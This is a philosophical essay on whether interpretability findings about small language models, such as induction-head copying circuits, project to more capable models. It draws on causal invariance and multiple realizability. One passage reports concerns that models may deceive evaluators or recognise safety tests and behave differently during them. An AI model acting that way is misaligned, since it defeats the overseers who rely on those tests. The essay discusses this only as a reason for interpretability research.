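# Extrapolating from mechanisms to more capable AI systems: causal invariance and multiple realizability

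## What is being inferred, and from what

Researchers can examine only existing AI systems, but many of their questions concern more capable systems that haven't been built yet. One way they can approach these questions is to extrapolate from mechanisms: they work out how a current system produces some behavior, then use that to predict what a more capable system will do. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped that reverse-engineering small language models might eventually help people anticipate safety problems in powerful future models.

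Two ideas from philosophy bear on whether we can extrapolate from the mechanisms of a weaker AI system to a stronger one. Causal invariance is the idea that some causal relations still hold when conditions change. It supports extrapolation, because such relations are a good guide to conditions nobody has seen. But if multiple realizability holds, meaning that different inner workings can produce the same behavior, the stronger system may not work the way the weaker one did.

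A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Suppose a small model continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat", and continues the repetition in any other passage that has begun to repeat. Someone predicts that a much larger model will do the same.

One basis for the prediction is test scores from models of different sizes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports results for three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When prompted with text that already contained repetition, all three kept repeating 100 percent of the time. Someone could predict from these scores that a larger model would do the same, without knowing anything about what happens inside the models.

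The other ground is an account of how the small model does its copying, and that account needs some background.

### How a small model copies

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The model then uses the final lists to compute probabilities for the next token. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head draws on is separate from what information it moves. Most transformers also have layers that process each position by itself. Elhage and colleagues left out these layers and studied models with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, a large model of that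 period, has 96.

A model's parameters, including those in its attention heads, are learned in training rather than written by hand. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them in many thousands of small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the model still predicts the next token. Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computation used in training.

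A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who describe it, carries out a particular computation. The copying circuit is a pair of attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer writes into each token's list a record of the token just before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the head in the later layer an induction head. When the text has reached the second "cat", the induction head finds the earlier position whose record is "cat" and raises the probability of the token there, "sat". The same steps then produce "on", and so forth to the end of the sentence. The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, so the circuit also copies random tokens and is not a table of memorized phrases.

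Researchers check an account like this by ablation. They disable a component, for example by replacing its output with an average, and measure what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in their small models and found that the induction heads were responsible for the behavior. In larger models, researchers usually look for such heads with a test described in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They feed in a random sequence of tokens twice and score every head between 0 and 1 by how much of its attention lands on the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. A high score shows what a head does on that input, but not which circuit produces that behavior.

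Someone who predicts from the circuit therefore infers that the larger model will have a similar pair of heads and will copy because of them.

### Where the two predictions differ

The two grounds agree about the cat sentence but support different predictions for a string such as three hundred b's in a row. The copying circuit matches recent content, which is the same almost everywhere in that string. The circuit can keep producing b's, but it can't distinguish the two-hundredth from the three-hundredth, so someone relying on it to make a prediction should expect trouble with stopping in the right place. Perfect scores on ordinary repetition don't reveal this problem and, if anything, make a string of b's look like the easier task.

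Guo, Yang and colleagues (*Copying Under Repetition*, 2026) ran the test on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at low to medium settings. They used fifty strings of each kind at five lengths from 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter, writing sometimes too many letters and sometimes too few. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of the single-letter strings. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, 2026) repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then corrupted some of the tokens at random. The models made exact copies less often when more of the repetition survived.

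This looks like a success for the circuit, and to some extent it is, since Wen and colleagues say that they chose their strings with the matching account in mind. But nobody has opened up the large models in question. Wen and colleagues inspected small networks that they had trained for the purpose, found one that mixed matching with some use of position, and offered the same explanation for the large models as a conjecture. Guo and colleagues describe another possible cause of overrunning: rounding in the arithmetic, which can leave a network's output unchanged however many further identical tokens arrive. (Their proof does not cover the way most large models encode position.)

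A person with no theory of circuits could also have predicted the failure by testing small models on single-letter strings. Guo and colleagues trained five conventional six-layer networks to copy. Near the longest length used in training, four of them copied about 97 percent or more of the random strings, but none averaged above 26 percent on single-letter ones. Knowing about the circuit gave a reason to run that test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues along these lines that the usual contrast between behavioral and mechanistic study is misleading, because well-chosen behavioral tests, especially of edge cases and breakdowns, are evidence about mechanisms.

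### Study system, target system, mechanism

Still, the two inferences start from different premises, and a few terms help distinguish them. The study system is the one somebody has examined, and the target system is the one the conclusion is about. Projection means applying a claim found true of the study system to the target system. A property is projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect the same of unobserved ones. These terms also apply outside AI. When neuroscientists record from the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision, a practice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* discusses, the macaque is the study system and the human is the target.

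A behavioral regularity is a stable relation between a system's inputs, size or training and its outputs, described without reference to its internal workings. The row of Pythia scores is an example.

The standard definition of "mechanism" comes from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists it first among the three most cited definitions. The paper describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions. Its example is a signal passing between two nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which drift across the gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the second cell's voltage.

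The copying circuit fits the definition. Its entities are the two heads and the lists of numbers they read and write, and its activities are attending and copying. The starting condition is a text that has begun to repeat, and the finishing condition is a higher probability for the right token. Organization matters because the head that writes the records has to be in an earlier layer than the head that uses them, so Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

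### What "more capable" can mean

The target system in these arguments is usually a more capable one, which can mean at least three things: more parameters, more training, or success on harder tasks. These are easy to conflate because they often occur together, but a system can have one without another.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with a share of those tokens made up of repeated material. One model with 800 million parameters performed like a model half its size when 0.1 percent of the data was repeated a hundred times. Repetition also harmed copying more than general prediction. With 3 percent repeated data at the most harmful rate of repetition, the model's ability to copy a paragraph fell as if it had shrunk by up to a factor of three, while general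 prediction worsened as if it had shrunk by at most 15 percent.

"More training" can mean more parameter updates or more training tokens. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), three models began to copy after about 38,000 updates, even though they had been trained on quite different numbers of tokens by then.

In most predictions about future systems, capability means success on harder tasks, which can't be measured on a single scale either. Wen and colleagues note that language models have reached gold-medal standard in mathematical olympiads, while the accuracy of the leading models they tested on longer copying tasks often fell well below 50 percent. Anyone who claims that a mechanism will persist in "more capable" models therefore needs to specify whether they mean larger models or models that succeed at particular kinds of task. A network with added layers has room to keep its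 old circuits, but it is less clear whether a mechanism will persist when a model begins to solve problems that its predecessors could not.

### The argument and the step in dispute

The argument for projecting from mechanisms uses the idea of an intervention, meaning a change to one variable made so that any effect on a second variable comes only through the first. Ablating an attention head is meant to be such a change.

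1. The causal relations in a mechanism are invariant under intervention: within some range, they continue to hold when somebody changes the parts or the surroundings.
2. Relations that are invariant in this way support claims about conditions that nobody has observed.
3. The target system is a new condition of that kind.
4. The target system contains the same mechanism as the study system. **(This is the step the reply attacks.)**
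5. Therefore claims about the mechanism in the study system project to the target system.

The notion of invariance in line 1 comes from James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. For line 2, Machamer and colleagues give an example from biology: if one base in a stretch of DNA were different, and the machinery of protein synthesis worked as usual, the resulting protein would bind more tightly. This claim holds only if the usual machinery is present and working, and line 4 states the same condition for the target system. The conclusion does not follow without line 4, but people who state the argument briefly tend to leave it out, as though a new system were simply a new environment for an old mechanism.

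Multiple realizability is the reason to doubt line 4. A function is multiply realizable if different mechanisms can perform it. A mousetrap, an old example in this literature, can work by a spring-loaded bar or by a sheet of glue, and a person who has learned how springs weaken with age has learned nothing about the glue. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used multiple realizability to deny that kinds of mental state are identical to kinds of brain state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* notes that such claims can also be about chemical, biological, social or mathematical types.

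Copying is multiply realizable in networks. Besides conventional networks, Guo and colleagues trained a two-layer network with built-in counters, which encode each token's distance from a marker as its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Together the four remainders identify any distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. Near 2,000 characters, the longest length in training, this network copied every random string in the test. So did a conventional network with a position scheme called Hard-ALiBi, which has no such counters. On strings of one repeated letter at about that length, the counting network again copied everything, while the conventional one scored about 6 percent. The counting network failed where the remainders begin to recur. On random letters it averaged 98 percent between 2,008 and 5,000 characters, but 0.35 percent at 5,008. A researcher who had studied only one of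 these networks, and inferred from the matching scores on random strings that the other worked the same way, would have predicted the wrong failures.

So line 4 needs its own evidence, which in practice is often indirect. Olsson and colleagues had ablations for their small models but not for their largest. They argued that many measurements, both of induction heads and of how much a model's predictions improve with more context, change smoothly from small models to large ones, and that the simplest explanation is a shared mechanism. They called this evidence circumstantial. Some of it is behavioral, so this projection from a mechanism still depends partly on a trend in behavior across model sizes.

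## The case for projecting from mechanisms

Woodward, a philosopher of science, developed his account of invariance to solve a problem about explanation. Many philosophers held that an explanation must cite a law of nature, and that a law has no exceptions. Biology, psychology and economics have few such laws, yet they seem to explain things. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, therefore proposed instead that a generalization explains an outcome if we can use it to work out how the outcome would change if someone or something changed its causes. Modest generalizations can meet this requirement. One example in Woodward (1997), *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, is a rule for how much taller a plant grows with more water and fertilizer. The rule fails for a plant heated to 1,000°C, but it still explains plant height under the conditions where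 it holds.

### What counts as an intervention

Woodward introduces interventions with a drug trial. Researchers give a drug to some patients, withhold it from others and compare how many recover. The comparison shows the effect of the drug only if the researchers' assignment of patients meets four conditions:

1. The assignment changes whether a patient gets the drug, and nothing else accounts for that change.
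2. According to the hypothesis under test, this change makes a difference to recovery.
3. The assignment affects recovery only through the drug. A trial breaks this condition if patients learn which group they are in and some of them recover because they feel hopeful.
4. The assignment does not correlate with other causes of recovery, as it would if the healthier patients had ended up in the treatment group.

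Steps between the drug and the recovery are exempt. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, assigning the drug will also affect the bacterium. The conditions don't require a person to act, so a natural process can also be an intervention.

The definition uses causal words, and Woodward accepts that it can't reduce causation to something simpler, but he denies that it is circular in a damaging way. To judge whether a trial meets the conditions, researchers need to know about other causal relations, such as what else helps patients recover, but not whether the drug itself works.

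A manipulation can look like an intervention without being one. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, imagine someone watering a plant with a high-pressure hose. The plant does badly because of the jet, not the amount of water. Ablation carries a similar risk. If a researcher replaces an attention head's output with values that later layers never receive in ordinary use, the model may copy badly because those layers malfunction, even if they didn't need the information the head normally supplies.

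### Invariance and its degrees

A generalization is invariant if it continues to hold while other things change. Woodward distinguishes changes in the background from changes in the variables that the generalization mentions. Any true statement stays true under some changes in the background. For example, "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would have stayed true if Mars had been somewhere else. But putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime, so the statement fails when someone intervenes on the variables it mentions.

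Correlations produced by a common cause fail in the same way. A falling barometer goes with storms because low atmospheric pressure produces both. If someone set the barometer's reading at random and held it there, storms would come and go as before, and the correlation would disappear. On Woodward's account, a generalization can explain something only if it holds under at least some interventions on its own variables.

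Relations above the threshold can be more or less invariant. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. On a flat, dry road the measurements could be very accurate, and the relation is causal, since pressing the pedal changes the speed. But a hill, a headwind, a different fuel mixture or clean spark plugs will change the relation. The engineering principles that describe how the engine works hold through all of these changes, so Woodward counts them as more invariant.

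That comparison is easy because almost anything that disrupts the principles also disrupts the pedal relation, while the reverse is not true. When neither range contains the other, Woodward looks to the relevant field to decide which changes matter. Economists don't mind that brain surgery could make people choose irrationally. But Robert Lucas argued that the Phillips curve, a historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment, breaks down once people expect the inflation that a government is creating, and economists do care about that kind of failure.

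Predictions about stronger AI systems depend on what changes with more parameters, more training or harder tasks. An ablation in a finished model doesn't test the effects of any of these. It can show that a circuit produces copying in that model, but not what would produce copying in a model a hundred times larger.

Haavelmo's car also makes it hard to use Woodward against behavioral evidence, because the pedal relation is a behavioral regularity and it passes his threshold. Many regularities about language models pass it too, because researchers choose the models' size and training data. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, intervened on the training data by including repeated text. They found that the models became worse at copying, a result they could state without describing a circuit. The case for mechanisms therefore has to be that they continue to hold under conditions where relations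 like the pedal's fail, since behavioral evidence can be more than correlation.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far the advantage of causal knowledge extends. Let X be the drop in atmospheric pressure, Y the wind speed and Z the reading on a barometer, all measured as differences from their averages. Suppose that

Y = 2X

Z = X + noise,

where the noise is random and independent of X. Someone who can't observe X directly records the other two and fits a straight line that predicts wind from the reading. The slope of that line is the covariance of Y and Z divided by the variance of Z. The covariance is 2·Var(X), because the noise has nothing to do with the wind, so

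slope = 2·Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(noise)).

If both variances are 1, the slope is 2/2 = 1. Suppose someone replaces the barometer with one whose noise has a variance of 3. The slope falls to 2/4 = 0.5, although the weather hasn't changed. A forecaster who still uses the old slope will predict twice as much extra wind as they should. The effect of X on Y is still 2, and anyone who knows it can calculate the new slope from the new noise variance.

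Then consider another region, where the wind responds differently to pressure: Y = 4X.

| Situation | Effect of X on Y | Slope of Y on Z |
|---|---|---|
| Original region, original barometer | 2 | 1 |
| Original region, noisier barometer | 2 | 0.5 |
| Original region, dial nailed at random readings | 2 | 0 |
| New region, original barometer | 4 | 2 |
| New region, noisier barometer | 4 | 1 |

The causal coefficient from the original region is wrong in the new one. The number of interventions it survived in the original region makes no difference, because they all changed the pressure and none changed the rule that links pressure to wind. In the last row, the slope is 4/(1 + 3) = 1, the same as at the start, so a forecaster who knew only the old slope would be right by luck, while one who relied on the old causal coefficient would predict half the true effect.

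More observational data may not reveal which relations are causal. Woodward gives two systems of equations for the same four variables that imply exactly the same statistical relations among them. Changing the third variable changes the fourth in only one of the systems, so an intervention on the third variable could distinguish them.

Woodward adds a test for choosing between such systems of equations. In the right one, it should be possible to change each coefficient without changing the others. Each coefficient then stands for a separate mechanism. This property would be very useful for projection, because a person could work out what happens when one mechanism changes and the rest stay the same. Woodward doesn't claim that real biological systems always have this property, and trained networks may not have it either.

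### What makes an explanation deep

Newton's explanation of why a dropped stone takes three seconds to land seems deeper than Galileo's. Hitchcock and Woodward attribute this kind of depth to generality about "other possible properties of the very object or system" being explained, rather than to the fact that Newton's laws apply to more things.

Two imaginary neural circuits illustrate the point. One is found in animals as different as snails and humans, and the other in a single species of snail. Generalizations about the widespread circuit apply to far more animals, but they may hold under exactly the same interventions on neural structure as generalizations about the rare one. If so, they don't explain any more deeply.

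Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. Perhaps the most fundamental, they say, is to include a variable that the other generalization leaves in the background. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration but omits the Earth's mass and radius. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so we can use them to calculate how long a stone would take to fall if the Earth were heavier, or on Mars.

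The depth of Newton's laws does help us project from the Earth to a different object, Mars, because physicists have good reason to think that, for a falling stone, the two planets differ only in the values of variables in those laws. The account of the copying circuit in a two-layer language model has no comparable variable for the number of parameters or the difficulty of the task, so we cannot insert a larger model's size and calculate how it will copy.

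Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, low-level generalizations drawn straight from data are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. In their example, old-fashioned institutional economics often described particular firms and markets well but explained little, while modern theory explains more but leaves out much of the detail. A low-level generalization may therefore give better forecasts than a deeper theory when conditions stay close to those already observed.

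### From one system to another

Woodward distinguishes a generalization's scope, which is the number of systems it applies to, from its invariance. His example is a law stating that the force of a certain kind of spring is proportional to how far it has stretched, with a fixed constant. Even if only one such spring existed, the law could be highly invariant, because it could hold however anyone stretched it. If the law turned out to fit both plastic and copper springs, its scope would be wider, but it would be no more invariant. A law can only be invariant under changes, and there may be no such thing as changing a plastic spring into a copper one.

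A third property, stability, is easy to confuse with these. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (2018), Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo point out that Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) uses "invariance" for whether a generalization still holds under interventions on its own variables. They use "stability" for whether it still holds when anything else changes. For the copying circuit, a test of invariance would alter what the induction head attends to and check whether the copied token changes accordingly. A test of stability would check whether this also happens in French or in computer code. Researchers can run both tests on a single model, but neither shows how many other models copy in this way.

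Whether a more capable model counts as a different system depends on how its developers produced it. If they continue training the same network, it remains the same system, although the training may change the mechanism that researchers studied. If they train a larger network from new random parameters, it is a separate system, and the case resembles the plastic and copper springs.

A defender of projection could reply that the relevant system is the training procedure, with model size as one of its variables. It then makes sense to ask whether the procedure still produces a copying circuit at larger sizes. This seems the right way to frame the question, but to answer it, researchers have to train models of several sizes and look inside them. Understanding how one model copies, however thoroughly, doesn't replace that comparison, and the answer is only secure for the range of sizes they tried.

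*Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (Woodward and Hitchcock, 2003) distinguishes intervention counterfactuals from other-object counterfactuals. "If this model lost its induction heads, it would copy less well" is an intervention counterfactual, and experiments on the model support it. "If another model were given this text, it would copy it in the same way" is an other-object counterfactual. Inferring the second claim from the first requires assuming that the other model contains the same mechanism, or differs from the first model only in ways whose effects are known. Similarly, the formula statisticians use to transport a causal effect to a new population depends on assumptions about what the populations share.

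### What AI researchers claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that because people don't understand models' internal mechanisms, "we cannot meaningfully predict" harmful actions that a model's creators didn't intend, which makes those actions hard to rule out.

As a general statement about prediction this is too strong, since a barometer predicts storms as long as nobody interferes with it. Amodei makes a better argument in a footnote about deception. He says that outward behavior is unreliable evidence of deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety tests, which a model may have learned to recognize and behave differently during. It also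 warns that high scores can come from shortcuts that fail when the inputs change. Such a test can mislead, as a barometer can when someone interferes with it, and in the case of deceit it is likely to do so just when people most need an accurate result.

However, Amodei wants researchers to perform something like a "brain scan" on the most advanced model itself, rather than project from a weak model to a strong one. He also describes a race between interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) and the growth of models' intelligence. That race would be much less urgent if researchers could safely assume that their findings about one generation of models also held for the next.

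*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks. These must concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, be falsifiable and be "causal-mechanistic", a requirement for which the paper cites Woodward's 2003 book. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, unlike an explanation of ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains "falsifiable" as yielding testable predictions.

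Ayonrinde and Jaburi also explain why matching a model's outputs is not enough. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same answers as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, its intermediate steps must also closely match the model's internal activity at each layer. This demanding standard would rule out an account that got the right answers by the wrong route. But they define it for a particular model on a particular distribution of data, so an explanation could meet it perfectly and still be false of the next model. They also acknowledge that an explanation of the model alone may reveal little about a larger piece of software in which the model uses tools or works with other models, a limit that bears on capability.

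Some researchers doubt that prediction requires causal knowledge. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared many models and found that certain attention patterns, which track violations of a rule, predicted which models would generalize according to hierarchical structure. Yet causal tests suggested that these patterns suppressed that behavior. This is good evidence that a feature inside a model can help predict how the model will behave on new inputs, even if the feature doesn't produce that behavior. But the paper found this correlation across a particular population of models, and it could change in models trained differently.

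Another objection is that the causal claims, even if correct, may not generalize far. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) grants that mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes within a system, but argues that such findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behavior that hold across environments and tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) advises treating mechanisms found in models as a source of testable hypotheses, although it mainly warns against taking them to be mechanisms in the brain or some other part of nature.

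### Knowing what would break a mechanism

The best case for projecting from mechanisms is that a person who knows a mechanism knows which changes would break it. The case is weaker if it also assumes that mechanisms are the same everywhere.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two ways one generalization can improve on another. The first is breadth, which means holding in more circumstances. "This gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping", since a carrier who lives nowhere near a bungee jump may drive recklessly instead. The second is guidance, which means naming the conditions the generalization needs. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" holds in exactly the same cases as "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", because the other kind of cholesterol is largely harmless. But a doctor can use the more specific claim to see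 which patients to worry about. Blanchard and colleagues argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth counts guidance as an improvement but cannot accommodate breadth.

Guo and colleagues trained a network with four built-in counters. Its high scores on random letters gave no sign that it would fail just past 5,000 characters, but anyone who knew how the counters worked could have calculated that limit in advance. This example clearly supports predicting from mechanisms, but it is unusually easy because Guo and colleagues designed the counters themselves. Researchers who study an ordinary trained network have to discover its mechanism and decide how finely to describe it, and they may miss a part that matters.

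Such a prediction is also useful when it fails. If a larger network copies 6,000 random letters without difficulty, the researcher learns that it isn't relying on those four counters alone. A break in a trend of scores is less informative because it doesn't show what has changed.

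## The reply from multiple realizability

The doubt about whether a stronger system contains the same mechanism goes back to an argument about pain. In the 1960s some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, quotes Hilary Putnam's objection from 1967. Putnam argued that anyone who identifies pain with a physical-chemical state has to find one that the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He allowed that evolution might lead to the same physical correlate of pain everywhere, but he thought this an ambitious hypothesis (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

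Philosophers say that different physical states "realize" pain in different animals, and they call those states its realizers. Putnam's objection was about what pain is, but Jerry Fodor drew a conclusion about scientific laws from the same observation, and his argument bears directly on extrapolation.

### Laws that ignore the realizer

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued against the view that every science reduces to physics. Suppose economics contains a law that events of kind S1 bring about events of kind S2. To reduce it, on the account Fodor attacked, we need three further laws:

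S1 ↔ P1

S2 ↔ P2

P1 → P2

The first two are "bridge laws", which match each economic kind with a physical kind, and the third is a law of physics. P1 and P2 have to be kinds that physics has laws about, and not every property is such a kind. Many objects have traveled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, for example, but no science has a law about them.

Fodor used the example of Gresham's law, the economic law that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing checks. A physical description that covered every such exchange would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Fodor thought it very unlikely that physics has laws about everything on that list and nothing else. Yet Gresham's law, if it is true, covers all these exchanges. He accepted that such laws usually have exceptions, and that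 whether economic kinds match physical ones is an empirical question.

He also claimed that evidence often confirms a generalization about events equally well whether or not those events have anything physical in common. If so, watching bad coins drive out good ones provides evidence about banknotes. Likewise, watching many language models continue a repetitive text provides evidence about the next model, whatever is inside it.

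Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, repeats an example of Putnam's that shows a drawback of generalizing in this way. A rigid round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch. Geometry explains why, and the explanation is the same for metal, wood and glass. But someone who knows what a particular peg and board are made of can also explain cases that the geometry doesn't cover, such as when the peg crumbles or the board splits.

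### Kim's jade argument

Kim did not dispute that mental states are multiply realizable. He argued that Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Suppose that geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. They seem to have excellent evidence that jade is green. Then they learn from their records that all the pieces were jadeite. They still have strong evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite.

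So "Jade is green" is not projectible, since the next piece may be nephrite. Kim notes that the statement could still support counterfactuals. If jadeite and nephrite are both green by law, then anything that was jade would be green. This matters for the argument from causal invariance, because a generalization can support counterfactuals even if we can't project it from our samples.

Kim backs up the example with a general argument:

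1. Many observations of Fs that are G have confirmed "All Fs are G".
2. Every F is also "F or H", whatever H may be, so the same observations are positive instances of "Everything that is F or H is G".
3. If that second generalization is projectible, the observations confirm it well.
4. It implies "All Hs are G".
5. Whatever follows from a well-confirmed statement is itself well confirmed, so the observations have confirmed a claim about Hs although nobody has looked at an H.

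Block gives a medical version. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. All of them also have "arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, we could infer from these cases that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though none of the patients had it. That conclusion is absurd, so the category is not projectible.

An obvious objection is that any kind can be split in two. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet geologists can still conclude that emeralds are green. Kim replies that we can generalize across the two halves when they are similar in the way we expect of a single kind, but not when they are as different as jadeite and nephrite.

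He then turns to pain, which functionalists, including Fodor, define by its role, meaning its typical causes and effects. On this view, to be in pain is to be in some state that plays that role. Suppose that one state plays it in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, and that nothing else does. Then to be in pain is to be in one of these three states. If that list is too mixed for projection, as Fodor's own talk of wild disjunctions suggests, then pain is too mixed for projection as well.

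Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. Kim argues that they shouldn't expect the same of Martians on that basis, since the regularity in humans depends on how their brains are wired. Psychology would then break up into separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on. Each could still be a good theory of the creatures it covered.

If Kim is right, test scores from small models that copy using induction heads would be evidence about other models that copy that way, but not about a large model that copies by some other means. This would be a problem for people who rely on test scores.

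How serious this is depends on how the geologists choose their samples. If half of all jade were nephrite and they picked pieces at random, the chance of drawing twenty pieces of jadeite in a row would be about one in a million. A large random sample would almost certainly include both minerals, and the geologists could then predict the color of the next random piece without knowing that jade was two minerals. Kim's problem arises when the sample leaves out one realizer entirely. Forecasts about stronger AI systems face this risk, because no sample of existing models can include one more capable than all of them.

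### Can different realizers share a law?

Kim's second argument was about causal powers. He claimed that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers, so instances of pain with different realizers belong to different scientific kinds.

McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, found an ambiguity in the last step. If two instances differ physically, some scientific classification separates them. Kim needs the much stronger claim that every scientific classification separates them, which is false. Astronomers who study orbits, for example, group bodies by mass, position and movement, regardless of what they are made of or whether anything lives on them. McClamrock accepted that there may be no interesting science of jadeite and nephrite together, but he thought jade a poor model for the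 kinds found in biology or computer science.

Computer science also has examples of multiple realization within a single machine. McClamrock points out that while a program runs, one of its variables may move between memory locations or from memory to disk, and may be compressed at some times and not at others. A processor can also use the same low-level operation for different jobs, such as setting the carry digit in a sum and adding a letter to a line of text. This makes projecting from mechanisms riskier, because finding a familiar component in a larger model doesn't establish that it does the same job there.

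Fodor answered Kim in 1997. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished disjunctive properties, such as being jade, from multiply realized ones, such as being in pain, and held that only the second sort are projectible. Block adds that Fodor regarded the list of things that could be jade as closed and the list of things that could realize pain as open, since there might be silicon pains even if there are none now. Block thinks this helps Kim. If a list of two minerals is too mixed for projection, an open list looks worse.

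Louise Antony and Joseph Levine made what seems a better reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. Things with a mass of one gram can differ physically in endless ways, yet having that mass is still projectible, meaning that we can generalize from some one-gram things to others. But we can do so only for properties that are lawfully connected with mass. From one-gram weights made of brass, we can predict how a one-gram weight made of wax will balance on a scale, but not whether it will melt in the sun.

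This seems right, and it changes the question from whether a multiply realized kind is projectible to which of its properties are. But it doesn't explain why systems that differ inside should share any interesting properties beyond the one used to pick them out. Fodor recognized this problem himself. In his reply to Kim, he asked why there is anything except physics, and Loewer (2009) used the question as a title.

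### Why unlike systems may behave alike

Block's first reason is that the laws of nature limit what can perform a given function. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in reality anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. His second reason is that selection, learning and design tend to give different systems the same useful features. For example, manufacturers make pens from many materials and to several designs, but someone who has examined a few dozen can be fairly confident that ink won't dissolve the next one.

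Block therefore separates two kinds of properties. "D properties" (for "design" and "Disney") are those that selection, learning or design produces within the limits set by natural law. "Realization properties" are peculiar to one way of building the thing. For example, after losing a hand, some people feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other. We have little reason to expect this in a creature whose brain has a different layout.

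Block's example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. When an animal has learned something about one stimulus, the probability that it will treat another in the same way falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. Shepard found this pattern in data as different as pigeons' perception of color and people's perception of Morse code. He also showed that, given some simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the pattern into it. Block expected even a general-purpose artificial intelligence to show it.

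If Block is right, Fodor and Kim were both wrong to ask whether pain is a kind without specifying which properties are to be projected. A category can be a good basis for projecting some properties and a poor basis for others, to varying degrees. Even jade supports some projection, because there are presumably limits on how a stone can come to look and feel like jade. A million green pieces of jadeite therefore give us slight reason to expect green nephrite.

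The distinction fits trained networks well, with training playing the role of natural selection. Guo and colleagues' counting network and their Hard-ALiBi network could both copy random strings, which training selects for, but they differed in whether they could copy long runs of a single letter, because that depended on how each network did its copying. Whether a stronger model will do well at what its developers trained it to do is a question about something like a D property, while how it will fail in unusual conditions is often a question about a realization property, for which behavioral evidence from differently built models is a poor guide.

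It isn't always easy to tell which is which. Block warns that people can invent an evolutionary reason for almost any trait. A person running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better not to think about the ankle, so it isn't obvious that evolution would make pain distracting, even though distraction makes animals attend to their injuries. People can just as easily invent reasons why training "must" have selected for a trait. Block also admits that nobody knows how tight the natural limits on a thinking system are.

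Rosenberg (2001) argued that natural selection causes multiple realization across the special sciences, and that in the long run it ensures that realizers differ enough to get in the way of shared laws. Block's view is fairly close to this, since he too thought that selection alone would produce only fairly superficial similarities. His case for deeper similarities rests on the natural limits, and nobody knows how strong those limits are.

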